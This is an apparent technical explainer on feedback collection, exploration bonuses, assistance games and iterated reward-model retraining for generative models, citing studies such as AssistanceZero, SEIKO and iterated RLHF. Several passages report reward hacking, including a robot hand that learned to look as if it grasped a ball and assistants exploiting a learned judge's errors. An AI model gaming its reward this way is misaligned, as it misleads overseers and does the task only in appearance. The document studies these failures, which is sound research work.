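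Simple regret and cumulative regret can rank learners differently. Suppose a cautious learner has a regret of 0.10 in every round. An adventurous one has a regret of 0.30 for five rounds while it tries unusual outputs, and 0.02 from then on. The adventurous learner is better by simple regret from the sixth round, but it is worse by cumulative regret until the 18th, when its total is 1.76 and the cautious learner's is 1.80. A user who gives up after ten rounds would have been better off with the cautious learner.

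Agnihotri and colleagues argue that simple regret suits the tuning of generative models because people usually assess the final system, not its behaviour during learning. This is convincing for a company that tunes a model with paid raters before releasing it, but less so for a generator that learns from its own users, because they see every poor output it tries while learning.

Low cumulative regret guarantees a decent final generator, because if the learner returns one of its T generators at random, its expected simple regret equals its average regret per round. The reverse does not hold, because a learner can produce terrible outputs for 99 rounds and an excellent generator in the hundredth. Neither measure fits some tasks well. A protein designer may need only one bright protein, so a generator that makes one very bright protein and a thousand useless ones has succeeded.

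### Three outputs and twenty labels

This example shows how a frozen reward estimate can go wrong and how exploration addresses the problem. A generator produces outputs A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Their true rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, so the rarest output has the highest reward. The penalty weight λ is 0.2.

The developer draws 20 outputs and has them labelled. The batch contains 14 As, 5 Bs and 1 C. The labels for A and B average to the correct values, but the single label for C gives it a reward of 0.2, which is far from correct.

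Tuning multiplies each probability by exp(reward/0.2) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With the frozen estimate, A and C get the same factor, e¹ ≈ 2.7, while B gets e²·⁵ ≈ 12.2, so the probability of C falls from 0.05 to 0.027. With the true reward, C would have got a factor of e⁴·⁵ ≈ 90, and its probability would have risen to 0.476.

The developer can instead add an uncertainty bonus to each estimate before tuning. The bonus is commonly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, because the typical error of an average shrinks at that rate. A bonus of 0.5/√n raises the estimate for A by 0.13, for B by 0.22 and for C by 0.50. The probability of C then rises to 0.113.

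| Generator | A | B | C | Expected true reward | Value J after the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Tuned on the frozen estimate | 0.374 | 0.599 | 0.027 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Tuned on the estimate plus bonus | 0.253 | 0.634 | 0.113 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Tuned on the true reward | 0.201 | 0.322 | 0.476 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The frozen generator is better than the untuned one, but its value is still 0.105 below the best possible. A developer who compared only the two generators would see the improvement but not this gap. Without new labels, its simple regret stays at 0.105 and its cumulative regret grows by 0.105 every round.

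Fresh feedback may do little to correct the estimate for C if the developer samples from the generator tuned on the wrong estimate. The next 20 outputs will contain only about 0.5 Cs on average, with a 58% chance of containing none. With the bonus, they will contain about 2.3 on average, and the chance of none falls to 9%. If two Cs appear and both get accurate labels of 0.9, the estimate for C rises to 0.67, the average of these labels and the original one. Tuning on the new estimate without the bonus then gives C a probability of 0.22, and the generator's expected true reward is 0.50.

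If the suspicion about C had been wrong and its true reward were 0, the round with the bonus would have had an expected reward of 0.368, compared with 0.374 for the frozen estimate. This loss is small next to the gain of 0.071 in the same round if C is worth 0.9. The bonus therefore raises the expected reward in that round if the chance that C is worth 0.9, and not 0, is above about 8.5%.

Exploration looks less harmful in this example than it often is, for two reasons. First, the bonus also favours B over A because B has fewer labels, and B happens to be better than A, which offsets some of the loss from the extra Cs. Second, the bonus moves the generator further from its starting point, which increases the KL penalty. If that penalty counts as a real loss, the bonus produces a net loss of 0.037 in that round when C is worthless and a net gain of 0.040 when C is worth 0.9. The case for exploring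 then depends mostly on what the learner can do with the answers in later rounds.

The example also assumes that outputs fall into three groups and that we can count the labels in each. Almost no two images or proteins are identical, so a real system needs another way to estimate the uncertainty in its reward model's predictions.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from knowing an answer before making it. For a generator,

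value of information = E[J of the best generator given the answer] − J of the best generator without it,

where the average runs over the answers that the learner thinks possible.

Suppose the developer believes that C's true reward is 0.9 with probability 2/9 and 0 with probability 7/9. The mean is 0.2, the same as the frozen estimate, so without further information the developer can do no better than the frozen generator, whose expected value is 0.325. If the developer could learn C's true reward first, the best generator would have a value of 0.449 if that reward is 0.9 and 0.322 if it is 0. The average is 0.350, so knowing C's reward raises the expected value by 0.025 each time the generator runs afterwards. Under the same belief, the round with the bonus lowers the value by about 0.020 on average and has a 91% chance of producing a C. If the labels are accurate, the expected gain from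 the next run roughly makes up for that loss.

The value of an answer depends on how much the model will be used afterwards. In the last round, an answer is worth nothing to a learner that minimises cumulative regret, because there is no later output to improve. A learner that minimises simple regret is judged only on its final output, so it can use every earlier round to ask for feedback.

An uncertain output is not always worth asking about. If a picture's reward lies somewhere between −10 and −5, a question about it would remove a lot of uncertainty without changing what the generator should draw. Dwaracherla and colleagues compared methods for choosing which answers to ask about, using a language model and simulated raters. Infomax chose the pair of answers for which the reward model was least sure what a rater would prefer. They note that it can waste questions on an answer that earlier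 feedback has already shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling chose answers according to their estimated probability of being the best, and it outperformed infomax although both used the same kind of uncertainty estimate.

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyses its learner by comparing the regret at each step with the information gained about the best action. A step with high regret can be acceptable if it greatly narrows down which action is best.

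### Learning and acting as one problem

Even with a bonus added, the system still estimates the reward first and then optimises it in a separate step. Shah and colleagues argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that learning what a person wants and acting on it should be a single problem, which they call assistance. They contrast it with reward learning, where one module works out what the person wants and another pursues it.

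Shah explains the difference between assistance and reward learning on TalkRL with the example of a robot baking a pie for Alice. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her at the office. All three pies have the same crust, so an assistance robot can plan to make the crust now, ask Alice about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie. A robot designed for reward learning can't form this plan, because its acting module can't choose to ask questions.

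A combined system would also ask better questions. Shah imagines a household robot whose only aim is to learn Alice's reward function. It would ask when she likes to eat dinner, which is useful, but also where she would want to hide if aliens landed. The second answer is part of her reward function too, but its value of information is close to zero because the situation will probably never arise. A separate learning module cannot account for this, since only the acting module predicts what the robot will face.

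The third advantage is that the robot can learn from what Alice does while it helps her. If she starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl without asking her. Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, extends this to evidence that people leave behind. An unbroken vase on a table suggests that somebody wants it unbroken. A system can form a prior from such evidence and update it as it interacts with the person.

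An image generator could work like the pie-baking robot. If it is sure that the woman wants water and a quay but unsure about the light, it can show her four pictures with the same quay and different skies. Each picture is an attempt to give her what she wants, and her response to the set can help the system learn which light she prefers.

Shah and colleagues also show that assistance is equivalent to reward learning if all communication happens in a first phase and all action in a second. Fine-tuning on a fixed reward model follows this pattern, with labelling first and tuning afterwards. It loses nothing if the labels already resolve all the uncertainty that matters, but it can't use the first generated pictures to decide what to ask next.

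### The game behind the argument

The mathematics comes largely from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which describes a game where a human and a robot receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human sees θ. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it by watching the human act. The shared reward gives the robot a reason to learn θ and the human a reason to teach it.

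In their example, the human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. She first makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.52, so she slightly prefers paperclips. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that she prefers paperclips and makes 90 more, for a total of 47.84. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1.00, but a robot that expects her to teach will infer that she is nearly indifferent and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. Her own items are worth 0.04 less, but the total is more than 3 higher. With a uniform prior, making one of each is her best move whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

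Many methods for interpreting feedback assume that people act as well as they can by their own standards, perhaps with some random error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is not always the best strategy in the cooperative game. A user who understands that the generator is learning may pick a picture with the wrong boats to teach it about the light. If the generator treats that choice as approval of the whole picture, it will also learn to draw the wrong boats.

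### Can a computer solve the game?

Finding the best strategy means considering every possible goal, every action and everything the robot might later learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden. The robot then needs to track only the state of the world and its current belief about θ. This makes the game far easier to solve than a general two-player problem with hidden information, but they caution that it "may still be very challenging". *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents methods that solve larger games, including one about cooking with various possible recipes, but describes these methods as still far from the high-dimensional real world.

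*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger game tractable, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals for the human, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. The human builds a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Correctly placing or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1 point.

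Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. With several adjustments, the assistant built 7% of the house. They believe PPO struggled because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on that prediction at the same time, from a very noisy signal.

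Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains a network to predict the goal and the human's next action, alongside its outputs for choosing moves. A search procedure uses these predictions to simulate the results of each move. In tests with a simulated human, the assistant built 27% of the house, and the human needed 158 building actions, compared with 200 when working alone.

The algorithm separates prediction from action only in its training method, so its success doesn't contradict Shah's argument. While it helps, the assistant still updates its prediction and chooses each move based on what it has seen so far. If it builds a wall too high and the human removes one block, it removes the other extra blocks.

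Theory has also advanced with *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the human and the assistant interact repeatedly. The paper measures "assistance regret", the gap between what the pair earned and what the best joint strategy in hindsight would have earned. It is therefore no longer fair to dismiss assistance games as unsolvable beyond toy problems, although a fixed grid of blocks is still much simpler than the space of all images.

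### What if the model of the user is wrong?

An assistant learns about θ by interpreting behaviour, so it needs a model of how people with different wishes behave. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even a slightly wrong reward function can lead to directly harmful behaviour. It proposes increasing the person's empowerment, roughly her ability to influence what happens, instead of inferring her reward function. This guards against a confident wrong guess, but an image generator still needs some estimate of her tastes to choose which pictures to show first.

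*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* simulated several kinds of people who were still learning their own preferences. An assistant with the correct model of how each one learned reduced regret for most of them. But when the assistant assumed that people already knew what they wanted and made only random errors, the result could be worse than no assistance. Bradley-Terry, the usual model of choices, makes the same assumption, which is a serious problem when users form their target along the way.

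Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of a human builder with recordings of five real people. Models that only maximised reward predicted people's actions badly and built much too fast. One of them finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while the real people finished 25%. Models that imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation and planning came closest, finishing 26% in three minutes, and tended to produce the best assistants.

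They then tested the resulting assistant with real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper got 1.7, and the human expert got 4.0. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions than they did alone. This is good evidence that a model fitted to a few recordings can be accurate enough to be useful. But the study did not include an assistant trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the team considered hard to apply in this game, so it doesn't directly show that assistance beats the usual method.

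The participants also knew what they wanted. Each built the same house five times from a transparent blueprint on the screen, which only the assistant couldn't see. The experiment therefore covers a target that differs between users, but not one that the user can only recognise or is still forming. Both cases are also missing from the game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which the human is assumed to know θ from the start.

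Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to language models but have not yet tried it. The goals would be written descriptions of tasks, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They expect this to encourage clarifying questions, because the assistant would be rewarded for the outcome of a whole conversation rather than a single reply. But the judge would be a learned scorer, so the assistant might learn to exploit its mistakes, as generators do with a fixed reward model. The method would also need a written description of every goal, which the woman with the harbour in mind can't provide.

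## Retraining the reward model as the generator changes

Assistance games require a model of the user and a way to plan questions. Most developers who collect fresh feedback use a simpler method, periodically refitting the reward model to labels on the generator's latest outputs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trace this practice to a 2022 paper from Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers had found their reward models unreliable on high-scoring answers because they had few labels for such answers.

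### Which mistakes new labels correct

A reward model trained on the original generator's pictures may give its highest scores to something the labellers never saw, such as a harbour under a solid orange sky. Tuning then makes orange skies common, and a fixed reward model would keep scoring them highly. Retraining corrects the error, because people reject the orange skies in the next batch and the refitted reward model scores them lower. Tuning fills each batch with whatever the reward model currently overrates, so people label the pictures for which labels are most useful.

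When the reward model underrates some outputs, however, tuning on its estimates makes them rarer, as with output C in the earlier example. The next batch may then contain none to label. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) calls this kind of sampling passive because it relies entirely on the generator's own randomness.

Retraining improves coverage but leaves the other assumptions of a fixed reward model unchanged. If 60% of labellers prefer pictures of bright harbours, the tuned generator still draws almost nothing else in the fourth round. If a user's wishes change, a reward model fitted to all her choices averages the new ones with the old. Developers also still have to decide how far to tune in each round. Gao and colleagues mention that labels can also differ from what the labellers want. They cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look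 as if it were grasping a ball. More labels from people who saw the hand from the same angle would not have helped.

Refitting the reward model can help even without new labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reweights the old comparisons to match the current generator. If the tuned generator is five times as likely as the original to produce a certain pair of answers, that pair counts five times as much. Repeating this during tuning led to a higher final reward than the standard method, which stagnated early. A reward model can't be equally accurate everywhere, and the weights shift its accuracy toward the answers the generator now writes. But reweighting can't make up for kinds of output missing from the old labels. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) supplies the missing comparisons by pairing outputs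 from successive versions of the generator, though it adds no new human judgements.

### A formula for several rounds

Gao and colleagues extended their single-round law, R(d) = d·(a − b·ln d), to k rounds of retraining. Suppose that each round moves the generator a distance of d/k. By the single-round law, it gains (d/k)·(a − b·ln(d/k)). Adding up k such rounds gives

R = d·(a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

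Retraining thus adds b·d·ln k to the target reward, compared with a single round over the same distance. With a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 20, one round gains about 2.0 because it runs well past the peak in target reward. Four rounds of length 5 gain about 2.6 each, or 10.3 in total, because each round ends and new labels arrive before the target reward starts to fall.

The formula assumes that a and b stay constant, so the fourth reward model must be as good a guide from its starting point as the first one was from the original generator. This could fail if, for example, people find it harder to choose between two good answers than between two mediocre ones. The formula also assumes that distances add up, so that four rounds of length 5 take the generator a distance of 20 from the original. The total would be less if a later round undid part of an earlier one.

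In this example, every doubling of the number of rounds adds 4.2, without limit. Gao and colleagues warn that the formula can hold only up to some number of rounds, because the single-round law breaks down at very short distances. They also point out that retraining does not reduce the losses already included in the coefficient *a*, such as those from ordinary noise in the scores. They derived the formula but left testing it over several rounds to future work.

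### Four rounds on AlpacaFarm

Wolf and colleagues ran such an experiment on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for language models. As in Gao's work, a large reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, simulated the labellers and defined the target reward. The generator had 410 million parameters, and the reward models that were trained on the labels had 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the large reward model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the team then tuned the generator for 6,000 steps. They ran nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

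They varied three decisions that a developer has to make in every round:

| Decision | Options compared | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Which labels to train on | newest only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; all labels so far | all labels so far |
| Which reward model to tune against | newest; average or lowest score of all; one model with averaged weights | little difference, except with larger reward models |
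| Where the generator starts | original; end of the previous round; a point in between | original |

In the first round, the target reward collapsed and fell below zero after the KL divergence from the original generator passed about 200. By the fourth round, the versions that started each round from the original generator kept a positive target reward even at high divergence. The gap between the learned score and the target reward also narrowed from round to round. But the gains flattened after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every version.

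Part of this improvement comes from having more data. The version that kept all its labels had 4,000 comparisons by the last round, up from 1,000 in the first. However, the version that used only the newest labels trained on 1,000 every time and still avoided the collapse, so it also matters which outputs the labels describe. Starting with 1,000 comparisons also left a lot of room for improvement. In Gao's experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 hardly beat guessing, so a developer who already has several hundred thousand may gain less from extra rounds than Wolf's team did.

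When each round continued from the previous round's generator, the generator overoptimised again in the second round, and its average target reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in its answers after so much tuning. Starting from a point between the original generator and the previous round's gave steady improvement but didn't fix the worst runs. Returning to the original generator avoids the problem, but it means repeating the tuning every time and limits how far the generator can move.

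The best version also doesn't test Gao's formula, because each round starts again from the original and the distances don't add up. The version that continued from the previous round is closer to the formula's assumptions, and it did worst. The formula allows for this result, since it predicts a loss from any round that is too long. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, a round of length 30 loses reward, and four such rounds lose four times as much. In practice, it is safer to collect new labels before the generator goes wrong, because later labels may not bring it back.

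It is also unclear whether repeated retraining converges. A reward model would be stable if tuning a generator against it, labelling the new outputs and refitting gave the same reward model again. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady convergence to a stable reward model, but it requires, among other things, that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the generator's outputs. They note that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition. For example, under the KL-penalised objective with λ = 0.01, raising an output's score by 0.1 multiplies its odds by about 22,000.

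The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that overoptimisation follows much the same pattern across model sizes, which makes it more likely that the basic result carries over. It is not known whether larger models would also level off after three rounds. Wolf's results suggest that some details depend on size. Using the average or lowest score of all four reward models came close to training on all the labels with the larger reward models, but not with the smaller ones.

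### Replacing choices with written criticism

A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, and thousands of such choices are expensive to collect. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether written criticism makes each judgement more useful. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, wrote 1,000-word stories, and a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert. The expert scored each output from 0 to 100 and wrote a detailed critique of it.

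The reward model was another copy of the small model, which also wrote critiques and scores. The most successful procedure worked as follows:

1. The expert grades several thousand outputs from the untuned generator, and the team fine-tunes the reward model to reproduce the critiques and scores.
2. The team tunes the generator against the reward model for a few hundred steps.
3. The expert grades a fresh batch of the current generator's outputs.
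4. The team fine-tunes the reward model on the new gradings and returns to step 2, continuing from the current generator.

For comparison, they also trained each generator directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings. This raised the stories' average score by 39 points and the plans' by 18. The table shows how much of that gain each of the other methods achieved and how many fewer gradings it needed.

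| Reward model | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated by rewriting its grading instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on smaller batches | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on larger batches | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rewriting the instructions takes little work, because the expert model only has to turn a few of its critiques into a list of grading criteria. But almost all of the benefit came from the first version of the list, and for the plans, rewriting the instructions worked no better than leaving the reward model unchanged. Fine-tuning the reward model continued to help in later rounds.

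Ye and Benton also provide direct evidence on coverage. They used reward models from different rounds, each to tune a fresh copy of the untuned story generator. The reward models from the second and third rounds recovered the full gain, but the first-round model, which had been trained only on the untuned generator's stories, did not. The later models had been trained on more gradings in total, but all of the models agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the untuned generator's. The later models did better only after several hundred steps of tuning, as one would expect if the new labels had improved their coverage.

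The written critiques made a large difference. When the team trained a reward model on the scores alone, with as many gradings as in the larger-batch version, the generator overoptimised within 200 steps in every round. A reward model trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. This is encouraging for users who can't describe what they want, since they may still be able to say what is wrong with a picture. The experiments didn't test that, however, because the expert worked from clear instructions about what to value.

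Step 4 is compatible with Wolf's finding that generators should go back to the original each round if the reward model gets its new labels in time. Ye and Benton also found that overoptimisation was hard to reverse. When they updated the reward model through its instructions, they had the expert grade 100 more outputs after every 50 steps to see whether the expert's scores had begun to fall. These checks and the gradings needed to choose among candidate instructions used most of the feedback budget. Ye and Benton couldn't rely on agreement between the reward model and the expert as a warning sign that used less feedback, because the expert's scores sometimes fell while the two still broadly agreed.

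Even with twenty times fewer gradings, a person would have to critique roughly 7,500 stories. At ten minutes each, that would take about 1,250 hours, which is too long for most individual users. The team studied only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and a language model may be a more consistent critic than a human expert. Asking the expert about the outputs on which the reward model was least consistent, or disagreed most with the expert, worked no better than choosing outputs at random. But the team tested this only for rewriting instructions, which could use just five to ten examples at a time.

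### Chemists who correct a property predictor

Drug designers have tried similar loops with human experts. In *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design*, Sundin, Voronov and colleagues (2022) used REINVENT, a program that generates molecules as text strings and learns to produce higher-scoring ones. Chemists normally set up the scoring by hand and adjust it by trial and error. The team wanted to learn the scoring from the chemist's reactions instead.

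In one test, a simulated chemist gave about 220 yes-or-no answers over two rounds, and the generated molecules came closer to its goal in each round. In another, a real medicinal chemist rated 100 molecules for how likely they were to act on DRD2, a dopamine receptor. The team fitted a reward model to these ratings, tuned REINVENT against it, and scored the results with a separate model trained on a large public dataset of DRD2 activity. The average score across three runs rose from 0.18 to 0.52. The best run rose from 0.33 to 0.85, but one run failed to improve, which the team attributed to poor starting data. The real chemist rated molecules from an existing collection, so this test did not show whether a person could correct the generator's own mistakes.

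*Metis*, a program with a graphical interface, shows chemists newly generated molecules, trains a reward model on their likes and dislikes, and returns the updated model to the generator for another round. *Human-in-the-loop active learning for goal-oriented molecule generation* (Nahal, Menke and colleagues, 2024) used Metis to test retraining with three chemists. The initial predictor of DRD2 activity was trained on 240 molecules built around only two basic structures. In each of three rounds, each chemist used a slider to judge 50 generated molecules. The team then refitted the predictor, giving more weight to confident answers. They also optimised two other properties, including general suitability as a drug.

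The table gives averages for the 500 top-scoring molecules from each run. The team again treated a model's predictions as the true activity.

| | No feedback | Chemist 1 | Chemist 2 | Chemist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted activity | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| True activity | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Average prediction error | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Difficulty of making the molecule | 3.04 | 2.75 | 2.82 | 3.08 |

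Without feedback, the predictor greatly overestimated the activity of the molecules it had helped create. Feedback from each of the three chemists reduced this error, but only the third chemist's feedback significantly increased true activity. With the first two, the error fell mainly because the predictor gave lower estimates. A developer who looked only at prediction error would have counted all three runs as successes.

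Chemists 1 and 2 misunderstood the task. The question on screen was how much they would "prioritize" a molecule as a DRD2 binder. Chemist 1 took this to mean whether it would make a good starting point for a drug, and so favoured stable molecules that would be easy to make. The generated molecules did become easier to make. More retraining would not have fixed the problem, because both chemists were judging the right molecules by the wrong standard. For chemist 3, the team changed the question to how strongly the chemist agreed with the prediction. Chemist 3 also had more experience in medicinal chemistry, so the rewording may not explain the whole improvement. All three were co-authors, and outside chemists might have found the task harder.

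In Nahal's simulations, the predictor's error dropped sharply after each round of feedback but soon rose again as the generator moved on to unfamiliar molecules. When the target was a score that combined fat solubility with ease of synthesis, asking for feedback every 250 tuning steps worked best. Waiting 500 steps or more could let the error grow, while 150 steps seemed to give the generator too little time to adapt. For DRD2, the interval made little difference. The team suggests three to five rounds as a starting point, similar to the number after which gains levelled off in Wolf's experiment.

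They also tried keeping the generator close to the molecules in the original training data. This gave the lowest error for the solubility score, but it severely limited the kinds of molecule the generator could find. A designer who wants variations on known drugs might accept that limit, but one working on a new target would probably need the feedback.

In 2025, *E-GuARD* used a similar loop to predict which molecules interfere with laboratory tests, but with simulated human scores. Both studies tried selecting the molecules expected to be most informative. In Nahal's simulations with DRD2, this reduced the predictor's error no more than picking at random from the generator's high-scoring molecules.

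## Choosing which samples to ask about

Retraining the reward model does little to help find a good output that the generator almost never makes. Suppose the brightest proteins belong to a family that the generator produces once in 10,000 samples. If a laboratory measures 2,000 samples, the chance that at least one comes from this family is 18%. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* cites a proof that learners that rely on chance to sample such outputs can need exponentially more labels as the KL penalty gets weaker.

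A learner can search more deliberately if it tracks where its reward model's predictions are uncertain. It can use this information during tuning to make the generator produce more outputs whose reward is uncertain, as Uehara's team did with SEIKO. Or it can leave the generator unchanged, draw many samples, and ask people only about the most informative ones, as Google DeepMind did with its nine-billion-parameter language model.

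### How SEIKO works

SEIKO starts with an untuned diffusion model and no labels. Uehara and colleagues then repeat four steps:

1. Draw a batch of samples from the current generator.
2. Get a noisy measurement of the target reward for each sample.
3. Refit the reward model r̂ on all measurements so far, along with an estimate ĝ of how far off r̂ might be.
4. Tune the generator to maximise r̂ + ĝ, minus two KL penalties, without taking any new measurements.

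The uncertainty estimate ĝ(x) should be large enough that the true reward of x almost certainly lies within ĝ(x) of the prediction. For a reward model that is linear in a list of features φ(x), there is a formula:

ĝ(x) = C · min(1, √(φ(x)ᵀ(Σ + cI)⁻¹φ(x))), where Σ adds up φφᵀ over the measured samples, I is the identity matrix, and C and c are constants.

The square root is small if the measured samples had similar features and large if they did not. If the features only record which of several groups an output belongs to, the square root becomes 1/√(n + c), where n is the number of measurements in that group, which is essentially the bonus from the example with outputs A, B and C. The general formula also works when no two outputs are identical, because measuring one protein reduces the uncertainty about others with similar features. Uehara and colleagues recommend taking the features from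 the last layer of a neural network.

Their other version resamples the measurements several times, trains a reward model on each resampled set, and gives every output the highest score predicted by any model in this ensemble. Given the scores 2.0, 2.2 and 5.0 from the earlier example, SEIKO uses the 5.0, whereas Coste's team used the lowest score to prevent overoptimisation. Caution makes sense with a frozen reward model because nobody will check whether the 5.0 was a mistake. SEIKO can use the highest score because doing so makes such pictures more common, and the next batch of measurements shows whether the score was right.

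The two KL penalties keep the generator close to the original, p₀, and to the previous round's generator, pᵢ₋₁. With weights λ and β, the objective in round i is

maximise E[r̂ᵢ(x) + ĝᵢ(x)] − λ·KL(p‖p₀) − β·KL(p‖pᵢ₋₁),

and its solution is

pᵢ(x) ∝ p₀(x)^(λ/(λ+β)) · pᵢ₋₁(x)^(β/(λ+β)) · exp((r̂ᵢ(x) + ĝᵢ(x))/(λ+β)).

Suppose λ = β, and an output had a probability of 1% under the original generator and 4% in the last round. Its starting weight is the geometric mean, 2%, which the exponential factor raises or lowers before rescaling. An output that the original generator can't produce keeps a probability of zero, as with a single KL penalty.

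For their theoretical guarantee, Uehara and colleagues set β to (i − 1)λ, so that the second penalty grows each round. Substituting this into the solution repeatedly gives a simpler form:

pᵢ(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(A(x)/λ), where A is the average of r̂ + ĝ over rounds 1 to i.

The second penalty therefore has the same effect as averaging the reward models from all rounds. A mistake in one of them has only a quarter of its original influence by the fourth round. But corrections also take longer to change the generator's output, because the old scores remain in the average.

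### What the regret guarantee says

The theorem compares SEIKO with any competing generator q, including the best possible one. As before, J is the KL-penalised objective with the true reward. Over K rounds,

J(q) − average of J(pᵢ) ≤ 2 · average of E[ĝᵢ(x)], where x comes from pᵢ.

In words, SEIKO's average regret is at most twice the average uncertainty about the outputs it produces.

The argument is simpler without the second penalty. If ĝ is large enough, the optimistic score r̂ + ĝ is never below the true reward and never more than 2ĝ above it, so the competitor's true value is at most its optimistic value. SEIKO's generator maximizes the optimistic score, so its optimistic value is at least as high as the competitor's. Its true value is below its optimistic value by at most twice its expected uncertainty. SEIKO's generator can therefore do much worse than the competitor in a round only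 if it makes outputs whose rewards are uncertain, and measuring those outputs reduces the uncertainty for later rounds.

This argument works with β = 0, so it supports the bonus but gives no reason for the second penalty. The full proof shows that the extra terms from that penalty cancel across rounds if β follows the rising schedule.

For linear rewards with d features, the average regret after K measurements shrinks in proportion to d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the regret takes four times as many measurements, and so does keeping it constant when the number of features doubles. The result assumes the true reward is a linear function of the chosen features on everything the original generator can produce. Nobody can check this assumption in advance when the reward is a picture's appeal or a protein's brightness.

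### Did the bonus help?

Uehara and colleagues tested SEIKO on three tasks, each with four rounds of simulated measurements. The fluorescent-protein task described earlier allowed 2,000 measurements. The second task allowed 10,000 measurements of how drug-like a molecule looks, and the third allowed 15,360 aesthetics scores for pictures of animals.

| Method | Protein brightness | Drug-likeness | Image aesthetics |
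|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 3.66 | 0.82 | 7.22 |
| PPO directly on the measurements | 3.63 | 0.76 | 6.13 |
| Greedy retraining | 3.62 | 0.72 | 6.24 |
| SEIKO, formula for ĝ | 3.84 | 0.86 | 8.17 |
| SEIKO, ensemble | 3.87 | 0.88 | 7.77 |

The fixed version used its whole budget on samples from the original generator. Greedy retraining collected new measurements every round but used neither the bonus nor the second KL penalty. It did worse than the fixed version on all three tasks, so fresh feedback on its own made the results worse. Greedy retraining also produced the least varied molecules, which suggests that it used much of its budget on near-duplicates. SEIKO got the best results on all three tasks with the same budget.

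These results don't show whether the bonus or the second penalty caused the improvement, because the greedy version lacked both. The published settings suggest the penalty may have mattered more, at least for images. In the formula, ĝ can't exceed C, which was 0.01 for images, while β was 1. At the exact optimum, a bonus of that size can change the relative odds of two images by at most 1% per round. For proteins, with C = 0.002 and β = 0.01, the limit is 22%, and for molecules it is a factor of 2.7. If the code follows the formula, the bonus had almost no influence on the images, yet this version of SEIKO got the highest aesthetics score.

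The settings also list a single β for each task, while the theorem uses a rising schedule, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the experiments. Running SEIKO with the second penalty but no bonus would show whether the bonus helps. Until someone does that, the results are good evidence for collecting feedback in rounds while limiting how far each round can move the generator, but weaker evidence for exploration.

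### Asking about the most disputed pair

DeepMind's experiment separates these effects somewhat better. Besides the fixed, periodic and live versions described earlier, Asghari and colleagues tested a live version with "information-directed exploration", which changes the method for choosing questions.

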